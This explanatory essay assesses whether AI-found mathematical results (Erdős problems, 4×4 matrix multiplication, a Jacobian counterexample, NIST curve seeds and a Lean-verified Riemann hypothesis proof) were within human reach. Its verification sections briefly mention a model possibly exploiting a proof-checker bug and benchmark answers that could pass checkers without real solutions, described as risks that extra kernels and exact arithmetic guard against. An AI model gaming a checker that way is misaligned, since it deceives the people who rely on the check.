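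KoishiChan, a user who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved, searched for one to #728 and found none. Tao called the result a milestone, but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. The closest was a 2015 paper in which Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem on a related question with a fixed k.

Other users asked Pomerance about the problem. On 11 January he replied that his method could probably give a similar result, with a lemma that the AI's proof also used. He then wrote a short note proving a stronger result than GPT-5.2 Pro's original one. This gives a fairly good upper bound on the difficulty of #728, since a specialist needed only days once asked, although he knew by then that the statement was true. Tao explains that Erdős's bad formulation of the problem is part of the reason the AI's solution was the first to address it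 explicitly.

### Neglected problems and famous ones

Bloom has long objected to using his list to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how hard people have tried to solve them. He thinks many of the problems AI has solved were forgotten ones that standard methods could solve, and #728 and the Google results fit that view well.

The way people use AI on the list also favours neglected problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto points out in his contribution to Alon and colleagues that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from trying whole lists. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts in which only 1 to 2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems. A second Google DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.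 A system that succeeds 2% of the time would solve about 14 problems on a list of 700, and these would tend to be overlooked problems rather than ones people had tried and failed to solve.

Adamczewski and Bloom make a clear exception for three problems. Problem #90 is the unit distance conjecture. Problem #146 asks how many links a network can have without containing a certain kind of sparse pattern. Problem #183 asks how large a network must be before colouring all its links with k colours forces a triangle of a single colour. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers with partial results on them. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of these problems by AI a "watershed moment".

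Partial results are useful evidence because they record serious attempts. A published bound that falls short of a full solution shows that someone competent worked on the problem, how far they got, and which approach they took.

### A random walk through the divisors

Problem #1196 was less famous than those three, but experts had worked on it. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, like {2, 5, 9, 21}. The set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in the set. Erdős conjectured that the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi also conjectured in 1966 that the score can't be much more than 1 if all the numbers are large. The best bound Lichtman could prove for such sets was about 1.40.

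In April 2026 Price gave this problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and knew nothing of the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who alerted experts. Lichtman said that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof.

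Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the idea as a random walk. The walk starts at a large number and repeatedly divides by randomly chosen factors until it reaches 1. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting its members therefore can't add up to more than 1. With the right starting points and steps, the walk visits each large number n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), which is the amount n contributes to the score, so the score can't be much more than 1.

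The right step is to go from n to n/q with probability

Λ(q)/log n

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or about 44%. It goes to 6 or to 3 with probability log 2/log 12 each, or about 28%. These probabilities always add up to 1, by a formula that every number theorist knows.

Much of the earlier work, from a 1935 paper by Erdős onward, can be seen in hindsight as a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor. Lichtman had already noticed that the 1966 bound fails by a factor of about 1.78 for a wider class of sets that suits this older approach, which helps explain why a different walk was needed. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and made "a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought there had been "some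 kind of mental block" and that the problem was perhaps easier than expected.

Nobody has found an earlier solution, though Tao sees hints and precursors of the method in the literature. There is also good evidence that the method is useful beyond this problem. Alexeev and colleagues use it to prove another conjecture from 1966 (#1217), to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and to settle a corrected version of a conjecture that specialists saw as unifying the area. AI also helped with these proofs, but for Lichtman's theorem people supplied the random walk and two of the key lemmas.

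The failures of Lichtman and others show that specialists were unlikely to find this proof, at least with the approach they were using. Those failures are much weaker evidence that specialists couldn't have found it, because everyone started with the same wrong move. The proof combines a well-known formula with an elementary observation about divisors, and both were available to Erdős in 1935.

### The unit distance conjecture

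No other Erdős problem that AI has solved had defeated so many people as #90, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point has four neighbours at distance 1. But it has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 5² = 3² + 4² lets you get there diagonally as well as straight along a row or column. If you shrink the grid until the distance of 5 becomes 1, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours one unit away. Erdős chose distances that occur in more and more directions, and obtained about

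n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number, and OpenAI's model found one that does.

Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In 1984, mathematicians proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody has improved on this limit since. Bloom put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

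Alon and colleagues published a simplified version of the AI's proof, in which the exponent is at least about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This guarantees more pairs than Erdős's grid only for extremely large n, so nobody could have discovered the construction by experimenting with small sets of points. People substantially improved the result within weeks.

The literature contained most of the ideas needed for the solution, but not the solution itself. The construction relies on infinite towers of number fields. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build these in 1964, and others had used them to design error-correcting codes. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard criticises the AI's paper for not citing closely related work. She notes that if a human left out such references, readers would assume that the author didn't know the work, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

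Will Sawin explains why an expert might have tried the right approach and then abandoned it. The grid consists of points from one number field, and the natural generalisation is to fix another field and take larger and larger regions. Every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the field grow.

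At least one person got close. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had briefly looked for a counterexample using a family of number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Although he made only one short attempt, his failure is more informative than those of the many people who tried to prove the conjecture, because he was looking for the right kind of object.

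The experts who commented on the proof disagree about what people could have done. Noga Alon writes that the AI did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Arul Shankar considers it "a very 'human' proof", though extremely ingenious. Wood believes that if people with the same expertise as the paper's nine authors had come together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the authors spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution.

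Wood's claim is unusually precise, since it specifies the people, the task and the time. Its weak point is the task, because telling people to look for a counterexample gives them a valuable hint when almost everyone believes the conjecture. Wood herself says that without the AI's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Tsimerman, who was already looking for a counterexample, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

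Timothy Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the hint that experts would need to find it, and this measure also supports Wood's claim. He suggests that three fairly general hints would have taken an expert a long way towards the proof: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that experts would have needed considerably longer hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture about the number of different distances among n points. If he is right, people had already found a harder proof, by this measure, in the same field without AI.

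Later work by mathematicians gives some support to Wood. Soon after the AI's disproof, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says that for any finite set of numbers, the sums of pairs and the products of pairs can't both be few. The four found sets of real numbers that break the proposed limit, but the conjecture for whole numbers remains open. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, lists the obstacles they faced: the right combination of existing ideas was hard to find, the number theory was not a standard tool in the field, and most people believed the conjecture. The same obstacles had hindered a human disproof of #90, but this time the mathematicians had an example to follow.

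## Mathematical objects that are hard to find and easy to check

Old papers and vague questions caused much of the uncertainty about the Erdős problems. Some mathematical questions instead ask for a particular object, such as a formula or a short algorithm, which anyone can test in minutes. Specialists often keep public tables of the best objects found so far, so new records are easy to recognise. It is harder to say whether people could have found the object themselves, and with what tools.

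### Counting multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h), the usual method computes each of the four entries of the answer as a sum of two products, such as af + bh for the top-right entry. This takes eight multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to get all four entries from seven products. His method computes the top-right entry as

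a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This still takes two multiplications, but Strassen uses each of these products again in another entry. The tradeoff is more additions. Shmuel Winograd later proved that no method works with only six products.

Strassen's method never changes the order of two factors, so it also works when the letters stand for matrices, for which the order matters. You can therefore multiply two 4 × 4 matrices by cutting each into four 2 × 2 blocks and computing seven products of blocks. Each of these takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Repeating the division into blocks for larger matrices increases the saving, so the number of operations for n × n matrices grows like n^2.807 instead of n³. An algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications would lower the exponent to 2.793.

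Finding such an algorithm is much harder than checking it, which only requires substituting numbers into equations. Each of the 48 products has one coefficient for every entry of the two input matrices and the answer, which have 16 entries each, so the algorithm is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients. These have to satisfy 4,096 equations, which a laptop can check in less than a second.

### AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

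In October 2022 Google DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a descendant of the game-playing program AlphaZero. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for an algorithm as a one-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm, and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

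People improved on another of AlphaTensor's results within days. AlphaTensor had lowered the record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from its algorithm, rewrote it step by step until one multiplication became unnecessary, and published a version with 95.

Kauers and Moosbauer then developed this into a general method. If two products share a factor, you can rewrite the pair as a different pair with the same total. A computer makes such changes at random, and occasionally two products merge into one. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, this random walk can start from the usual method with 64 multiplications and also reach 47. It uses no neural network, so AlphaTensor's record was within reach of people with a fairly simple program. But they described their method after AlphaTensor had shown that 47 was possible.

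DeepMind's next system, FunSearch, had a language model write and rewrite short programs that build mathematical objects. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to look for cap sets in eight dimensions. Such a cap set is a set of points, each with eight coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (counting modulo 3). The largest known one had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking the result means confirming, for each of 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

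AlphaEvolve extended this approach to longer programs. In May 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues announced in *AlphaEvolve* an algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which they called the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting for 56 years. People had given the system a standard program that starts with random coefficients and adjusts them to reduce the errors in the equations. The language models improved this program, which then found the coefficients.

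### Other routes to 48

Igor Kaporin announced a result similar to AlphaEvolve's record in a paper that appeared in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. He used nonlinear least squares, a textbook method that adjusts the unknowns to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention his earlier result in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*.

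AlphaEvolve's language models probably hadn't just absorbed Kaporin's solution. You can disguise a matrix multiplication algorithm by changing coordinates before and after the multiplication, which alters its coefficients but not the number of products. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) report in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no such change turns Kaporin's algorithm into AlphaEvolve's, and that Kaporin's requires complex numbers.

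Within about a month of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from its algorithm. They studied the algorithm's symmetries to narrow down which changes were worth trying. Their version works in any number system where you can divide by 2.

Much older methods reach 48 or fewer under looser rules. In 1968 Winograd noticed that

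x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has more products, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so you can compute each once and reuse it for several entries. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 8 products for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the entries, or 48 in total. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46.

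Both methods require x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂. This is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so the methods can't replace Strassen's for large matrices. They do refute the looser claim, common in popular accounts, that before AI nobody could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications.

| Year | Found by | Multiplications | Works for | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
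| 1968 | Winograd | 48 | Numbers that can be multiplied in either order | No |
| 1969 | Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any number system | Yes |
| 1970 | Waksman | 46 | As for Winograd, if halving is possible | No |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| 2024 | Kaporin | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Any system where halving is possible | Yes |

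In October 2026, the records for multiplying 4x4 matrices with methods that work on blocks were still 47 multiplications modulo 2 and 48 elsewhere, according to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026). The first 48-multiplication version without complex numbers also needed 315 additions and scalings, and the latest needs 204. Another variant, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), loses less accuracy to rounding.

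The reduction from 315 to 204 operations makes a surprisingly large difference. If every operation takes the same time, the first version needs about 10.84 × n^2.7925 operations for large matrices, and the usual form of Strassen's method needs about 6 × n^2.8074. The first version is therefore faster only for matrices with more than about 10¹⁷ rows, which no computer could store. With 204 operations, the factor 10.84 falls to 7.375, and the algorithm becomes faster than Strassen's at about a million rows. So AlphaEvolve's algorithm was better than Strassen's by the measure it was built to improve, but it used more total operations at any practical size.

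### A human record that nobody can beat

In 1976, Julian Laderman found an algorithm that multiplies two 3 × 3 matrices using 23 multiplications. AlphaEvolve also searched for algorithms for this size, and its result used 23. Other researchers had used ordinary logic-solving software to find thousands of different algorithms with 23 multiplications, but none with 22.

Several proofs in autumn 2026 explain the failures, at least modulo 2. In September two papers showed that at least 21 multiplications are necessary, and in October *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proved that the minimum is 23. An algorithm with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, so it too needs at least 23. An algorithm that uses fractions such as ½, as the 4 × 4 record does, might still need fewer.

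A proof of this kind limits machines as well as people, so no AI can find an algorithm for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices modulo 2 that uses fewer multiplications than the one Laderman published half a century ago. Nobody knows the minimum for 4 × 4 matrices, so nobody can say how much of the possible improvement AI has already made.

### The Jacobian counterexample

To refute the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has to send different points to the same place and have a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant. Monash Lens points out that maps with either property alone are easy to find. The map that Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 has both.

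Anyone who can handle fractions can check the first property. The map's third component is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. At (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0, because every term contains x. At both points the first component is −1/4 and the second is 0, so the map sends them to the same place.

A patient person can check the determinant by hand without the tedious full expansion, by computing it at a few random points. The three components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14. If it were anything other than the constant −2, it would equal −2 at no more than 1.4% of the points whose coordinates come from a list of 1,000 numbers. In that case, the chance that five random points from this set would all give −2 is less than one in a billion. A computer algebra program can do the full expansion in seconds and remove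 the remaining doubt.

Tao explains the map as multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic one, Q. Different nearby pairs (L, Q) never give the same cubic if the root of L is different from both roots of Q. A small change to the polynomials moves the three roots of the cubic only slightly, so you can still tell which one came from L. Tao guarantees that L and Q have no root in common by fixing a nonzero value for their resultant, a number that is zero exactly when they share a root.

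Tao also shows that there are only three kinds of three-dimensional slice to consider, because symmetries turn all the others into one of these. One of the three works. The hard part for a mathematician would have been thinking of using the multiplication map, after which there would have been very few options to try.

David Speyer's explanation, posted two days after Tao's, uses even older geometry. Any point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines, and for certain other curves there are three. A point of the plane can be described by one of these tangent lines and a position along it, so three tangent lines give three descriptions of the same point. These descriptions merge only on the curve. Gao shows how a change of variables pushes the places where they would merge to infinity, which makes the determinant constant. He calls the mechanism "strikingly classical".

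Mathematicians also had a partial precedent from the 1990s, when Sergey Pinchuk constructed a polynomial map of the real plane that sends some different points to the same place although its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The map didn't refute the conjecture, which requires a constant determinant, but it showed that a polynomial map can be one-to-one near every point without being one-to-one overall.

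Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By this standard, people understood most of the counterexample within a week. That makes it more plausible that they could have found it, but AI helped produce the explanations. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation one day after Alpöge's post. Tao says he discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several calculations.

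Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, goes further and describes Tao's article as a report of AI-generated thoughts. This seems too strong, since Tao doesn't say in his disclosure which ideas came from the chatbot. But Weinreich is right that an explanation written with AI is poor evidence of what people could have worked out without it.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

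People had been looking in the wrong place for another easily checked discovery. Many secure connections on the internet rely on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + b. Some values of b may make the encryption easy to break. A US standard adopted in 2000 derives b from a long number called a seed, using a hash function that scrambles it irreversibly. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

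An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for the answer in 2023. In October 2026, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

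The check is to run the generator again and compare its output with the published seeds. Suppose the clock counted seconds and the right time could lie anywhere in a ten-year period. That gives about 3 × 10⁸ starting values, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that any of the starting values would produce a particular seed by accident is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Even someone who tried a million different generators would have practically no chance of a false match.

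No list of phrases, however long, would have contained the answer, so the failed searches are no evidence of how hard it is to find the right generator. In the same way, failed proofs of a false conjecture don't show how hard it is to find a counterexample. Comparing half an hour with three years is also misleading, because three years is how long the bounty was open, not how long anyone spent on generators started from a clock.

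Claude's contribution was probably to doubt the recollection, or at least to try something else. That was valuable, and the answer makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible. But it is hard to call the answer beyond human reach, because a person originally ran the generator, and any programmer who had suspected the clock was involved could have tested the idea.

### Pencil and paper or ordinary software?

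A specialist with the ordinary search software of the time and a similar amount of computing is a fairer human baseline than an unaided person. Researchers in this field have used numerical optimisation and logic solvers for years, and AlphaEvolve's own result came from a numerical program that language models had improved. Strassen and Laderman found their algorithms without a computer search. Solving 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns looks superhuman next to their work, but that comparison mostly shows that computers are faster at arithmetic. By the fairer standard, a 48-multiplication algorithm was within human reach, since Kaporin had already found one.

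Software also affects how hard the Jacobian map is to find. Tao's argument against brute force concerns polynomials with no special structure, but Alpöge's map has a scaling symmetry. Replacing x, y and z by tx, y/t and z/t² multiplies the three components by 1/t², 1/t and t. A searcher who required this symmetry and the degrees 7, 6 and 4 would have had only 20 coefficients to choose and 23 equations to satisfy.

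This symmetry also gives a simple way to ensure that the map has no inverse. The third component can contain only the terms x, x²y and x³z, so it is always divisible by x. Any solution whose third component is not just a constant multiple of x would therefore be a counterexample, by the same rule about factors that van den Essen used.

Conventional software can often solve systems of this size. The searcher would not have known the right scaling in advance, but if each variable's exponent lay between −3 and 3, there would be only 343 combinations. This count assumes that the components scale by the same three exponents as the variables, as they do here. Trying different degrees would have added more cases, and some of the systems might have been too hard to solve. Still, this looks more like a project for a determined specialist with a computer than a search through all polynomials of degree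 seven.

The calculation benefits from hindsight, as van den Essen's derivation does, though perhaps less, because imposing a symmetry to shrink a search is a standard technique. Moosbauer and Michael Poole used it in February 2025 to reduce the record for 5 × 5 matrices to 93 multiplications. AlphaEvolve matched this number three months later but didn't beat it.

One reason nobody found the map this way may be that an earlier result led mathematicians to look elsewhere. Gao recounts that they had reduced the conjecture to maps of degree three, but then had to consider every number of variables. Anyone guided by that reduction would have looked at simple polynomials in many variables rather than complicated ones in three.

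Two studies from early 2026 tested simpler methods on problems like those AlphaEvolve had made famous. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote some of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems as ordinary optimisation problems and gave them to two standard solvers, one commercial and one free. Without special adjustment, the solvers matched the best known results, including those found with language models, and improved on several.

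*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests simple methods that keep the language model but remove most of the machinery around it. In one of them, the model writes many programs independently and the researcher keeps the best. The simple methods matched or outperformed the elaborate ones. For the mathematical problems, how people had set up the search and what knowledge they had put into the prompt mattered more than the extra machinery.

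The first study shows that some records need no language model. The second doesn't show how much the model contributes, because every method it compares uses one. Neither shows that ordinary solvers would do as well on larger problems, or on problems that are hard to write as a list of equations. But anyone who claims that an object is beyond human reach because an AI-guided search found it should first let a competent person try to find it with a standard solver.

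### Benchmarks of open problems

Two benchmarks collect unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. HorizonMath has 101 problems, each of which requires finding an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate, a better solution to an optimisation problem, or an object that may not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems, run by Epoch AI, has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program.

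The problems are open, so a model can't repeat a published solution unless the mathematicians overlooked one. The checks are less dependable than those for matrix multiplication. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value agrees with a reference value to many digits, which is evidence that the formula is right but not a proof. Close agreement can be a coincidence, as with e^(π√163), which differs from a whole number by less than 10⁻¹² but isn't one.

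A submission could also match the reference value without providing a formula, by writing out the digits or computing them numerically. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, so its supposedly automatic check still depends partly on a model's judgement.

Rounding can cause similar trouble with algorithms. Alexey Smirnov found a way to approximate the product of two 3 × 3 matrices with only 20 multiplications, as accurately as you like but never exactly. A checker that ignored errors smaller than one in a million would accept this as an improvement on Laderman's algorithm, which uses 23. The checker has to use exact arithmetic to rule it out.

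Checking programs can also reject correct answers. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its benchmark because their checkers might not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Adamczewski and Bloom say that writing a separate checker for each problem takes a lot of work and is prone to mistakes.

Even a perfect checker can't confirm that an object doesn't exist. If a problem asks for a counterexample to a true conjecture, every attempt will fail, but the failures won't show that the task is impossible. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of its 50 problems, or 5 to 20 of them, can't be solved in the required form. A system that found every object that exists would therefore score only 60 to 90%, and its failures on the rest would look the same as those of a system that wasn't good enough.

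## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody has read through

A single counterexample would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis is true, so settling it required a proof. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found the first proof in November 2026, after others had failed for 167 years. Computers have checked every step, but nobody has read the proof through.

### A long record of failure

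The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the points where it equals zero determine how many primes lie below any given number. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on a single line in the complex plane.

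Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis keeps the primes from straying too far from the pattern expected on average. For example, the usual estimate of the number of primes below 10¹² is about 37.6 billion, which is 38,263 too many. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is less than about 1.1 million, and that in general it grows at most slightly faster than the square root of x, where x is the upper limit. Until November 2026, nobody could prove that the error stays below x^0.99 for all large x, or below x to any other fixed power less than 1.

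The Riemann hypothesis is probably the best-documented case of sustained human failure in mathematics. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and by 2020 mathematicians had proved that more than five-twelfths of the zeros do. Yates mentions hundreds of theorems that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", so many people needed the result and couldn't prove it. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong.

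These failures are better evidence of difficulty than the failures on the unit distance conjecture, where most people had tried to prove something false. Computers had confirmed that more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function lie on the line, few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, and most who worked on it tried to prove it. But nobody knows how many people made a serious attempt, and the problem's reputation probably scared many away. The attempts also weren't independent, because people learned from each other which techniques to try.

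In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt by Claude that raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and that people did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, just as 100% of whole numbers are non-squares even though there are infinitely many squares. Maynard seems to have been right about those approaches, since the successful proof took a different one.

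### How to check 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17.5 million lines, but no paper. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file had comments and that the code was about seven times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

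1. Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is every step valid?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. A careless Lean version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. This mistake makes the Lean statement false, so no proof of it could pass Lean's check. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong theorem will then pass.

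Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Members of the Lean community put this statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathlib had no statement of this hypothesis, so the release includes its own, and people have to judge whether it is right. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives an example of how changing one symbol could make the statement false. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, which the statement excludes by requiring the real part to be greater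 than 0. If it said "greater than or equal to 0" instead, it would be false.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't simply assume something it should have proved. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid, accepted every file. A second kernel, which other people wrote independently, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

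Checking the proof with one kernel would not have been enough, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless wrote a checker called con-leche, which accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

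The checks leave hardly any doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why it is true or show whether a short proof exists. Buzzard said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

They also don't show that an explanation in English is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean code for an earlier AI proof, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, didn't correspond to the written argument. Alpöge's release couldn't have this problem because it had no written argument, but the guides that people are now writing could.

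### Stepanov's argument and a chain of √X steps

In his note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on an easier relative of the hypothesis, about equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in arithmetic modulo a prime p. In this version, the number of solutions differs from p by at most a fixed multiple of √p. André Weil proved this around 1940 with deep methods from algebraic geometry, and in 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof for many of these equations.

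Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones. For example, (x − 2)³ has the zero 2 three times, so this zero has multiplicity 3. If every solution is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m solutions. This bound is sharp enough only if m is large, and in the usual version of the argument m is about √p.

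This is hard to transfer to whole numbers. You can recognise a repeated zero of a polynomial by taking the derivative, which is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, and Alpöge writes that multiplicity over the integers would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

He and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. Alpöge says that ideas from a simpler "toy setting" led them to consider applying such lifts one after another. The proof has to control the sum of Λ(n), the function from the random walk on divisors, over all n up to some limit X. Alpöge says Claude suggested using √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X = 1,000,000.

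Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but then asked what else the length could be. The question makes sense if each lift stands in for one unit of multiplicity, since Stepanov's multiplicity is about √p. So a human expert who already had the idea of a chain might have guessed its length from the analogy. The step also resembles the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, where the model let the degree of a number field grow without limit. In both cases the AI used a construction that gets more complicated as the problem gets larger, but two examples are too few to say that AI has a special talent for this.

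Alpöge's 41-day timeline begins on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. His starting point therefore included work by a competitor's AI. He also writes that one of the two ideas in the toy setting was already "new and shocking", which may refer to the same result.

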